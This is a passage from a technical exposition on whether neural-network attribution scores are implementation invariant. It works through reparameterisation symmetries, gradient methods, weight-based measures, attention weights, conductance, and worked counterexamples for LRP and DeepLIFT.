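This much invariance also removes a lot of information. Consider a lending model with two outcomes, let f be the negative logarithm of the probability p of the correct one, and perturb a single input. Then

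(∂f/∂ω)² = (∂p/∂ω)² / p² and G = (∂p/∂ω)² / (p(1 − p))

so FI = (1 − p)/p. The gradient has cancelled out. If p = 0.8, every input that affects the prediction at all gets 0.25, whether it is the applicant's income or a detail that barely changes the probability.

With more than two classes, scores for this objective can range from 0 to (1 − p)/p. An input that only moves probability between two wrong classes gets 0, but the score still does not reflect how much probability moves. Perturbing a whole image at once typically gives the maximum, because so many pixels can usually push the probabilities in any direction. The measure then depends only on p and is largest when the network gives an image's correct class a low probability. This fits one use Shu and Zhu propose for it, detecting potential outliers in a dataset.

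## Changing the weights without changing the function

A reparameterisation changes a network's weights but not its output for any input, whereas a change of unit changes the inputs themselves. Reparameterisation can happen unintentionally. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that if a network has more freedom than its function needs, training may end at either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending on where it started. They consider it undesirable for attribution scores to differ for this reason.

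### Ways to rewrite a network

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the rewritings that common kinds of network allow. The first four rows of the table come from their list. The rewritings in the last two rows change the number of hidden units, the units between the inputs and the output.

| Change | Example | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder hidden units | 2·ReLU(x₁) + 5·ReLU(x₂) = 5·ReLU(x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁) | layers that apply the same function to every unit |
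| Scale a unit | 3·ReLU(2x − 4) = 6·ReLU(x − 2) | ReLU units |
| Flip a unit's signs | 3·tanh(2x) = −3·tanh(−2x) | tanh units |
| Refactor linear layers | 1·(x₁) + 1·(x₂) = 1·(x₁ + x₂) + 0·(x₁ − x₂) | consecutive layers with nothing nonlinear between them |
| Split a unit | 4·ReLU(x) = 1·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x) | any hidden unit |
| Add units that cancel | ReLU(x) = ReLU(x) + 7·ReLU(x − 1) − 7·ReLU(x − 1) | any network |

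Refactoring works because two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ compute W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix M

(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x = W₂W₁x

In the table's example, M replaces the hidden values x₁ and x₂ with their sum and difference.

The ReLU case takes slightly more work. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v, so it contributes v·ReLU(z) to the next layer, where z = wᵀx + b. Multiply w and b by a positive number a, and divide v by a. The unit now receives az. If z is positive, ReLU(az) = az = a·ReLU(z). If z is zero or negative, ReLU(az) and a·ReLU(z) are both zero. Either way

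(v/a) · ReLU(a·wᵀx + a·b) = (v/a) · a · ReLU(wᵀx + b) = v · ReLU(wᵀx + b)

The next layer and all later layers therefore receive the same inputs as before. The bias has to be scaled by the same factor as the weights. At x = 3, both 3·ReLU(2x − 4) and 6·ReLU(x − 2) equal 6, but 6·ReLU(x − 4), which keeps the old bias, equals 0. The factor a also has to be positive, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

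The digit classifier in the Kindermans experiments had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. Each unit has its own scale factor, for a total of 3,072. The units in each layer can also be arranged in 1,024! orders without changing the function, a number with more than 2,600 digits.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that, for a fixed ReLU architecture, every quasianalytic map that preserves the function at all weight settings is a combination of reordering and positive scaling. Quasianalytic maps are a broad class of smooth maps. Some weight settings also allow other changes. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(0·x − 1) is always off, so changing its bias to −2 leaves the function the same. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that, when no layer is narrower than the input, a non-negligible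 share of weight settings allows no such extra changes.

### One architecture or any architecture

Deng and colleagues distinguish two ways in which networks can be equivalent. Two networks that compute the same function may share an architecture (the number of layers and units and how they connect) and differ only in their weights, or they may have different architectures, as when someone compresses a large network into a smaller one. Implementation invariance covers both cases, while invariance within one architecture covers only the first.

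Implementation invariance implies invariance within any one architecture, because two weight settings that give the same function are two networks with equal outputs. The converse is false, and the gradient divided by the number of hidden units is a counterexample. Within one architecture that number is fixed, so the score depends only on the function. But splitting a unit in two without changing the function increases the number of units, so every score shrinks.

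Passing a test that reorders and rescales units is a still weaker condition, because two sets of weights in the same architecture can compute the same function without being related by either change. For example, a layer of three ReLU units can compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) by using two units for x₁ and one for x₂, or the reverse.

### Scores that use only the function

Many scores are implementation invariant by a short argument. Suppose a method uses the model only by evaluating f, or its derivatives with respect to the inputs, at various points. Now replace the network with another that gives equal outputs everywhere. The values of f are equal at every point by assumption. The derivatives are equal too, because

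∂f/∂xᵢ = limit of [f(x with h added to xᵢ) − f(x)] / h, as h goes to 0

and the right-hand side contains only outputs. Every number the method obtains from the second network therefore equals the number it obtained from the first, and so does the final score. The argument still works if the method chooses its next point from earlier results, as Guided IG does when it follows the gradients. The first point is the same for both networks, so the first result is the same, so the second point is the same, and so on.

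This covers all the methods in the opening comparison. The gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients use nothing from the network except its derivatives with respect to the inputs, and occlusion and the baseline Shapley value use only its outputs.

The gradient depends only on the function, even though backpropagation computes it layer by layer by multiplying weights together, because the chain rule guarantees that the product is the derivative of the whole function. When the rescaled ReLU unit above is on, it contributes (v/a) · (a·w) = v·w to the gradient, the same as before rescaling. Sundararajan and colleagues stress that this guarantee is specific to true derivatives. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT lose it because they replace the derivatives with other quantities.

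### Kinks, step sizes and random draws

The proof requires the derivatives to exist, but a ReLU has no derivative at zero. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, wrote the ReLU in three equivalent ways and computed the derivative of each at t = 0 in TensorFlow. The result was 0 for ReLU(t), 1 for t + ReLU(−t), and ½ for the average of the two.

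Integrated gradients can give completely different scores to two formulas for the same function if the whole path lies on a kink. The larger of two inputs, max(x₁, x₂), equals both x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ReLU's argument is always zero, and TensorFlow sets the ReLU's derivative to zero there. The first formula therefore gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, and the second gives the reverse. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that integrated gradients is undefined here, but the software still returns scores. A completeness check does not detect the problem, since both pairs of scores add up to 1. Bolte and Pauwels prove that the software's derivatives always integrate to the correct total along a line. They also prove that these derivatives equal the true gradient almost everywhere, so a path chosen at random is very unlikely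 to run along a kink. The main risk is exact ties, such as two pixels that match each other in both the image and the baseline.

Numerical integration is less of a problem than it might appear. Software replaces the integral in integrated gradients with a sum over a limited number of steps. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, ten steps that use the gradient at the end of each give

(1/10) · (0.2 + 0.4 + … + 2.0) = 1.1

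when the exact score is 1. But every network that computes x² gets 1.1 from this sum, because the sum uses only derivatives of f at fixed points. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives the same proof for a variant that follows a different path. The coarse steps break completeness, not implementation invariance.

Two networks that compute the same function get different scores only if the number of steps differs. With 300 steps the score is about 1.003, so an analyst who used 10 steps for one network and 300 for the other would find a difference that has nothing to do with the weights. Using more steps shrinks such differences. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps, which usually come within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) found in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that about 128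 steps were enough for the image classifier AlexNet.

Random sampling works similarly. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) states that its own method satisfies the axiom only if both networks use the same random draws. With fresh draws, even one network can get two different scores, which is why Hesse and colleagues mark Expected Gradients as failing the axiom when it uses a single random baseline. In the earlier SmoothGrad example, where the exact score at 1°C is 0.84, a score from 50 noisy copies varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Someone comparing two networks should either fix the random seed or check the difference between their scores against how much one network's scores vary between runs. Without a fixed seed, the axiom holds approximately, and the approximation improves with more draws.

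### Importance read from connection weights

Some scores are computed directly from the weights rather than from the function. A simple one sums the absolute values of the first-layer weights leaving each input. For ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), both inputs get 1. Rewriting the first term as the equivalent 0.1·ReLU(10x₁) raises the score of x₁ to 10. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) objects that large first-layer weights do not indicate importance if the later weights are small. The same objection applies to L1 penalties. The paper describes multiplying the weights along each path from input to output as better.

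Two early measures take such products in networks with one hidden layer. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ the weight from that unit to the output. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021), which applies both measures to forecasts of radon levels in an underground laboratory, gives them as

Garson: cᵢ = Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼvⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼvⱼ| )

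Olden: cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

Scaling a ReLU unit multiplies wᵢⱼ by a and divides vⱼ by a, so both measures survive it. They survive reordering as well. Garson's measure still fails within a single architecture. In the formula above, vⱼ cancels, and every hidden unit has one point to divide among the inputs, however little it affects the output. Compare

½·ReLU(x₁) + ½·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁) + ½·ReLU(x₂) + ½·ReLU(x₂)

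Both networks have three hidden units and compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). Garson's scores are 2 and 1 for the first network, and 1 and 2 for the second, so the ranking of the inputs reverses.

Olden's measure does better, because in networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs it cannot change when the function stays the same. If the input moves far enough in almost any direction, each ReLU unit eventually stays either on or off, and moving far enough in the opposite direction reverses which units are on. Each unit therefore contributes wᵢⱼvⱼ to the gradient at exactly one of the two ends, so Olden's score is the sum of the gradients at both ends. Those gradients depend only on the function, so the score does too.

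Networks with different architectures can compute the same function but have different Olden scores. *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (2018) uses the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The right-hand side has an Olden score of 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2, whereas a linear model with a weight of 1 has a score of 1. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the score's extension to deeper networks, which sums the products of the weights along each path and ignores biases and activation functions. With two hidden layers, the score can change even within one architecture. ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) and ReLU(ReLU(x) − 0·ReLU(−x)) both equal ReLU(x), but the first has a score of 2 and the second has a score of 1.

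Even where Olden's measure is invariant, it gives little information about an ordinary input, because it describes the function's slope at the far ends of its range.

In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how changing a network's weights without changing its function affects classifiers that take the weights as input. They did not test attribution scores. They trained 480 small ReLU networks, each of which stored a picture of one of six shapes as a function from position to value, and used the classifiers to identify which shape each network had stored. A classifier that used summary statistics of the weights was right for 96.7% of the 120 test networks. Cha and colleagues then reordered the hidden units and rescaled them by powers of two between 1/16 and 16, which did not change the stored pictures. Accuracy fell to 24.2%, not far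 above the 16.7% expected from guessing. A classifier that ignored the order of the units fell from 96.7% to 20.0%, so rescaling alone can greatly reduce accuracy. A classifier that used only the networks' outputs at 81 points stayed at 100%.

Cha and colleagues avoided this damage by first rescaling each unit so that its incoming weights and bias had a standard length. The statistics classifier then scored 97.5% both before and after the change. The weights did contain the information, but the first classifier had found it through regularities of scale that the pictures do not determine.

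### Attention weights

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, one from every token in the sequence. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they are another set of numbers that people often read as importance scores, one for each token.

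But different weights can give the same average. If three tokens supply the numbers 1, 2 and 3, weights of ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓ give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that this is typical of long sequences. The vectors in a head occupy a space of dimension d. If the sequence has more than d + 1 tokens, some combination of changes to the weights sums to zero and leaves the average the same. The original weights are all positive, so they stay positive if the changes are small enough. Infinitely many sets of attention weights therefore give the same output.

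They then examined BERT, a language model whose heads have dimension 64, on Wikipedia samples of up to 128 tokens. They subtracted the part of each head's attention weights that had no effect on the head's output, and called the rest *effective attention*. Raw and effective attention were identical for sequences of fewer than 64 tokens, but the correlation between them fell as longer sequences increased in length. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked at the token that marks the end of a text segment. This peak was absent from effective attention, so it did not affect the head's output.

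This is weaker than a violation of implementation invariance. Brunner and colleagues fix one input and vary the attention weights directly, whereas a real network computes those weights from the input. They do not construct a second network that uses the alternative weights and computes the same function on all inputs. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts only alternatives that the head's own computation could produce. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that the remedy, effective attention, is hard to interpret because it can be negative and need not add up to 1. Brunner and colleagues had acknowledged this, but thought the signs might be informative.

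A simpler example does show that raw attention violates the axiom. If the weights that produce a head's value vectors are all zero, the head adds nothing to the output, whatever its attention weights are. Two transformers can then compute the same function with completely different attention weights in that head. However, attention weights stay the same under one large family of rewritings. A head computes them from the product of its query and key weight matrices, and refactoring these matrices as in the linear example leaves the product unchanged.

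### Credit for hidden units

Implementation invariance concerns scores for inputs, which any two implementations share. Their hidden units may have nothing in common. In the linear example from the table, one network has the hidden values x₁ and x₂, and the other has x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the inputs 3 and 1 in both networks. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend the method to hidden units with a score called *conductance*, which is the part of the integrated gradients that flows through a unit y:

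Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

The conductances are 3 and 1 in the first network, and 4 and 0 in the second. Both pairs are correct, because the units compute different quantities in the two networks. Only the layer totals have to match, since conductance satisfies completeness.

We can require more of a score when the architecture is fixed. Scaling a ReLU unit changes the scale on which its hidden value is measured, so it affects scores for hidden units as switching an input from grams to kilograms affects input scores. The table shows the effect on conductance and on the three scores that Dhamdhere and colleagues compare with it. Internal influence is the gradient of the output with respect to the unit's value, averaged along the path. The last column gives each score's correlation with the drop in output when Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters (groups of units) in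 an image classifier. They used the ten filters with the highest scores on each of 100 images.

| Score for a hidden unit | After scaling the unit by a | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | multiplied by a | 0.07 |
| Internal influence | divided by a | 0.49 |
| Gradient times activation | same | 0.92 |
| Conductance | same | 0.79 |

The two scores that do not change under rescaling track the drop much better. This is partly expected, because switching a unit off has the same effect whatever its scale. Dhamdhere and colleagues also warn that the test favours gradient times activation, which approximates the effect of switching off one unit. In another test, they used each score to pick five filters and trained a classifier on those filters alone. Averaged over four tasks, accuracy was 69% with conductance, 57% with gradient times activation, 49% with internal influence,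 and 47% with activation.

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) makes the dependence on the implementation explicit by defining the influence of hidden units relative to a *slice*, a chosen cut that divides the network into a lower and an upper part. The hidden values at the cut are the inputs to the upper part, so implementation invariance applies to that part as it does to any function. If two networks have the same values at the cut and the same function above it, their hidden units there should get the same scores, however many layers lie on either side. If the values differ by more than order and scale, comparing the scores requires first deciding which units correspond, and there may be no good match.

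## Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT: scores that depend on how a network is built

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT start from a network's output and divide it among the units of the last hidden layer. They then divide each unit's share among the units that feed it, and continue down to the inputs. Both methods need only one backward pass, so they take much less computation than integrated gradients. But each division uses the values and weights of hidden units, which can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Whether the final scores also differ depends on the rule for dividing.

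### The backward rules

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP. Suppose unit j has received a share Rⱼ of the output, known as its relevance. A unit i in the layer below has the value aᵢ and contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. Let zⱼ be the sum of all contributions to unit j. The basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to the contributions:

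Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The shares become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

The z-plus rule avoids cancellation altogether by counting only positive contributions. If zᵢⱼ⁺ equals zᵢⱼ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

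For example, if a unit with relevance 4 receives contributions of 6 and −2, the basic rule passes down 6 and −2, and the z-plus rule passes down 4 and 0. The epsilon rule with ε = 1 passes down 4.8 and −1.6, so 0.8 of the relevance disappears.

Versions of LRP also differ in how they treat a unit's bias. Some include the bias in zⱼ, so part of the relevance goes to the bias and never reaches the inputs. Others leave it out and divide all the relevance among the inputs.

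DeepLIFT works with changes instead of values. The method, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), runs the network on a reference input, which serves as the baseline, and on the actual input, and records how much every unit changes. It then gives each step in the network a multiplier, the contribution per unit of change. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU with input z and output y, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δz. To score an input, DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each path from that input to the output, adds the products, and multiplies the total by the input's change. The scores satisfy completeness.

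Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to fix faults in the gradient. With ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes 10, although the output barely changes. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives x a score equal to the output, which rises continuously from 0. Integrated gradients gives the same score here.

### Two equivalent networks with different scores

Sundararajan and colleagues built a pair of networks to show that both methods break implementation invariance:

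A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two formulas are the same when x₁ is at least 1, and both outputs are zero when x₁ is below 1. The networks share an architecture and differ only in two biases, so a method that scores them differently also fails the weaker requirement of invariance within one architecture. At (3, 1) both networks output 1. The first three rows of the table are the scores that Sundararajan and colleagues report, with a baseline of zero where the method needs one. The last two rows follow from the rules above.

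| Method | Network A: x₁, x₂ | Network B: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP as reported | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, basic rule with biases included | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues do not name the LRP rule they used, but they cite *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016). The epsilon rule in that paper leaves the bias out of the denominator, and with a negligible ε it reproduces Sundararajan and colleagues' numbers. In network A, the outer ReLU receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. Without the bias these sum to 2, so the rule splits the output of 1 into 3/2 for x₁ and −1/2 for x₂. In network B, the contributions are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the shares are also 2 and −1.

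According to the paper, LRP and DeepLIFT scores depend on how a network is built because both methods replace derivatives with finite differences, which do not obey the chain rule. The paper writes this as Δf/Δg ≠ (Δf/Δh)·(Δh/Δg), where h is a value computed between g and f. As printed, the two sides are equal, because Δh cancels. The problem arises when a unit has several inputs. DeepLIFT calculates a ReLU's slope from the change in its total input, with all the inputs changing at once, and then applies that slope to each input separately.

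In network A, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, giving a slope of ½ that halves the contributions of both inputs. In network B, the outer ReLU has a slope of 1. The threshold affects only the inner unit, whose input rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so only the contribution of x₁ is multiplied by ⅔. The position of the threshold therefore determines whether both contributions are scaled down or only that of x₁. With true derivatives, the position makes no difference because every active ReLU has a slope of 1.

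### When relevance propagation is gradient times input

The basic rule passes the test because, in a ReLU network, it is a roundabout way of computing gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues show this, as does *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT. The proof works down from the output. Suppose that in some layer every unit's relevance is its value times its gradient, Rⱼ = aⱼ·∂f/∂aⱼ. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f itself. The basic rule, with the bias included in zⱼ, then gives a unit in the layer below

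Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

The ratio aⱼ/zⱼ equals the ReLU's derivative, since both are 1 when unit j is on and 0 when it is off. By the ordinary chain rule, the sum therefore equals aᵢ·∂f/∂aᵢ. Repeating the step down to the inputs gives xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ.

The basic rule is therefore implementation invariant in ReLU networks wherever the gradient exists. It also has the same faults as gradient times input, such as a lack of completeness. In the example, the scores add up to 2 although the output is 1, because the biases account for the remaining −1.

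The counterexample depends on biases. In a ReLU network without biases, it makes no difference whether the denominator includes them. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero also becomes gradient times input, because every unit's value at the reference is zero and so Δy/Δz equals y/z. Each method therefore gives the same scores to any two bias-free ReLU networks that compute the same function, except where the gradient does not exist.

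### Cancelling units and the z-plus rule

The z-plus rule gives equal scores to networks A and B but fails a simpler test. For positive inputs, let f = x₁, computed by a single hidden unit ReLU(x₁). At (1, 3) the output is 1 and the z-plus rule gives scores of (1, 0). Now add two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x₂), one with an output weight of 1 and the other with an output weight of −1:

f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

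The function is the same as before, but the output unit now receives contributions of 1, 3 and −3, and the z-plus rule drops the −3. The positive contributions add up to 4, so the scores change from (1, 0) to (0.25, 0.75). Most of the credit now goes to x₂, which has no effect on the output, so the rule also violates the dummy axiom. If the two new output weights are 33 and −33, x₂ gets 99% of the credit. The basic rule keeps the −3 and still gives (1, 0), as does DeepLIFT with a zero reference.

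Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, built the same construction into VGG19, a large image classifier. They arranged four pictures in a grid and gave each its own classification head, connected only to that picture. They then inserted a layer that copied the features each head needs and added two units. One unit held the sum of all activations from the three pictures disconnected from that head, and the other held its negative. The two cancelled in the next layer, so every output stayed the same. Under the z-plus rule, however, nearly all the relevance moved to pictures that could not influence the output. The paper shows this in heatmaps and gives no summary number.

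Dropping only some of the negative part reduces the damage. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) describes the gamma rule, which multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. It equals the basic rule when γ = 0 and approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows. In the example with output weights of 1 and −1, x₂ gets 3γ/(1 + 4γ).

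| γ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic rule) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| no limit (z-plus rule) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

According to Rao and colleagues, 0.25 is a common choice.

Guided backpropagation's scores also depend on how a network is built. It computes the gradient but discards any negative signal that arrives at a ReLU on the way back. This happens inside the network, although Pahde and colleagues group the method with the implementation-invariant ones on the ground that it uses only the gradient of the whole function. ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) + 7·ReLU(x − 1) − 7·ReLU(x − 1) are the same function, but at x = 2 guided backpropagation gives a score of 1 for the first formula and 8 for the second, where it drops the −7 and keeps the 7. It can also miss an input that matters. In network A, the output falls as x₂ rises whenever the outer ReLU is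 on, yet Sundararajan and colleagues point out that x₂ always scores zero because the signal that reaches its ReLU is negative. Guided backpropagation passed the shift tests of Kindermans and colleagues, but this did not show that it depends only on the function.

### Rescaling a unit

Rescaling a ReLU unit multiplies its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divides its outgoing weights by c. All of these rules except the epsilon rule give the same scores after rescaling. Every contribution to the unit is multiplied by c, and so is their total, so the proportions stay the same. The unit's output is also multiplied by c, which cancels the division of its outgoing weights, so its contributions to the units above it don't change. No contribution changes sign, so the z-plus rule keeps the same ones as before.

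The epsilon rule fails because ε stays fixed while everything around it grows:

c·zᵢⱼ / (c·zⱼ + ε) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε/c), for positive zⱼ

Rescaling the unit by c has the same effect as dividing ε by c. In most of their tests, Rao and colleagues used ε = 0.25 for fully connected layers. A unit whose contributions total 1 then passes on 80% of its relevance. Rescaled by 10, it passes on 98%, and rescaled by 1/10, it passes on 29%. The difference vanishes as ε goes to zero. Rescaling every unit to a standard length beforehand, as Cha and colleagues did for their classifiers of weights, would also remove it.

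### Rewriting the network first

Defenders of LRP can accept these failures and standardise the network before scoring it. This procedure, called canonisation, replaces a network with another that computes the same function in an agreed form. In practice it mainly removes batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer recentres and rescales each unit's value during training, using the statistics of the current batch of examples. After training the statistics are fixed, so the layer only multiplies by one constant and adds another. Pahde and colleagues fold these constants into the neighbouring layer:

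s·(wᵀx + b − μ) + β = (s·w)ᵀx + s·(b − μ) + β

Here w and b are the weights and bias of the linear layer, μ is the stored mean, β is the learned offset, and s is the learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation.

Merging batch normalisation into the linear layer before it can move the entire score from one input to another. Suppose the linear layer computes x₁ − x₂ and batch normalisation multiplies the result by −1. At (1, 3) the output is 2. If the layers stay separate, the z-plus rule passes the 2 down to the unit x₁ − x₂ and then assigns it all to x₁, the only input with a positive contribution to that unit. After merging, the layer computes x₂ − x₁, and the rule assigns the whole 2 to x₂. The merged network's scores are better, because raising x₁ lowers the output.

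Merging is harder when a ReLU sits between the normalisation and the next linear layer, as in the DenseNet family of image classifiers. Pahde and colleagues first swap the order of the normalisation and the ReLU, replacing the ReLU with a version with an adjusted threshold, and then merge as before.

The early evidence for canonisation was visual. In *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020) compared merging with the older practice of skipping normalisation layers during the backward pass. They judged the heatmaps from merging to be better for two convolutional networks, one with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST digits and the other with 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs. For a fully connected digit classifier with 97.4% accuracy, neither procedure gave usable heatmaps, as both highlighted the whole centre of the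 image whatever the digit. A similar classifier trained without batch normalisation, with 97.8% accuracy, gave good heatmaps. These two classifiers compute different functions, so comparing them does not test implementation invariance, but it does show that merging was not a sufficient remedy.

Pahde and colleagues tested canonisation more systematically, on four families of image classifiers and a network that answers questions about pictures. They measured the scores' faithfulness, complexity, robustness, localisation and response to a change of target class. Their main dataset had 50 ImageNet classes with up to 640 images each. Canonisation generally helped every architecture, but its effect varied across these measures.

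Canonisation is good practice because it removes a common source of arbitrary differences, but it does not make the scores depend only on the function. Pahde and colleagues call the rewritten network the canonical form of all models that compute the function. That would be true only if any two equivalent networks ended up identical. Networks A and B contain no batch normalisation, so canonisation leaves them unchanged and their scores still differ. It also leaves the two cancelling ReLU(x₂) units in place. A more thorough procedure could merge identical units, which would fix that example but not the difference between A and B.

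### Whether using the network's structure reduces noise

Another defence of scores based on internal structure is that they look less noisy than gradients and find the relevant object more reliably. Rao and colleagues tested this with grids of four images from different classes, each of which the network recognised with at least 99% confidence on its own. They measured the fraction of positive attribution that fell on the correct image, so an even spread would score 0.25. At the input layer, the gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients put positive scores outside the correct image nearly as often as inside it. LRP, with the z-plus rule in most convolutional layers, did well at every depth and performed best overall.

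The result depends heavily on the rule. Rao and colleagues varied γ and found poor localisation at values up to 0.01, particularly at the input layer, and high localisation at larger values. In the cancelling example, those low values give x₂ almost nothing and the larger ones give it a substantial share. Rao and colleagues' explanation is that a rule which favours positive contributions preserves the signs that the scores already have near the output. The heatmap then depends largely on the last layers, and it looks clean partly because it leaves out negative contributions in between.

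The z-plus rule also does badly on another kind of test. Binder and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the area under the curve of the falling output. A smaller area means that the scores found the pixels that matter. On 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places, they compared three settings of the epsilon rule with two settings of a rule that weighs positive and negative contributions separately. The z-plus rule, one of those two settings, came last on both datasets, about 49 to 51 points behind the next worst. They did not report the z-plus setting on CIFAR-10, where the epsilon rule scored 37.1 and the other setting of the separate rule scored 56.1. The test has a weakness, since scrambled images are unlike the training data, but its results do not support the idea that a smoother heatmap is more accurate.

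Blurring the heatmaps from integrated gradients can also reduce noise without giving up implementation invariance, because it uses only the scores. Rao and colleagues tested this on VGG19 with a blurring window 257 pixels wide on images of 448 by 448. The blurred map at the input localised better than Grad-CAM, a popular method that scores regions in the last convolutional layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores rose from 0.3 to 0.78 after blurring. A map this coarse can show which object mattered but not which pixels. Blurring gradient times input worked on VGG19 but not on networks with batch normalisation.

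The clearest practical advantage of LRP and DeepLIFT is speed. Someone who needs millions of explanations may have enough compute for one backward pass per explanation but not for 100.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

In a transformer's attention heads, the attention weights and the value vectors they multiply both depend on the input. The LRP rules above divide relevance among the terms of a sum, so they do not specify how to divide it between the two factors of a product. CP-LRP (2022) treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. AttnLRP (2024) gives half to each factor, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into attention weights.

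*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors is not implementation invariant. Take f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where f = 24. A network that computes (x₁x₂)·x₃ gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which is then split equally between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). A network that computes x₁·(x₂x₃) gives (12, 6, 6) by the same rule.

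CP-LRP has a more extreme version of the same problem. For a product x₁x₂, it gives all the credit to whichever factor is treated as the value, so swapping the factors' roles moves all the credit to the other input.

To test the effect in a trained model, You and colleagues used linear attention, which omits the softmax. The head then computes the matrix product QKᵀV, and can multiply either QKᵀ or KᵀV first without changing the result. They gave two networks the same weights but opposite orders of multiplication, and trained them to about 85% accuracy on small MNIST images. The correlation between the two networks' scores was 0.79 for AttnLRP, and 1 for both integrated gradients and leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to one pixel or token at a time.

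Standard transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, so the multiplications cannot be regrouped this way. You et al. suggest that standard attention may break the axiom under other rewritings, but their experiment does not show this. Transformers' normalisation layers cannot be merged either, because layer normalisation computes a new mean and spread for every input and so is not a fixed linear step.

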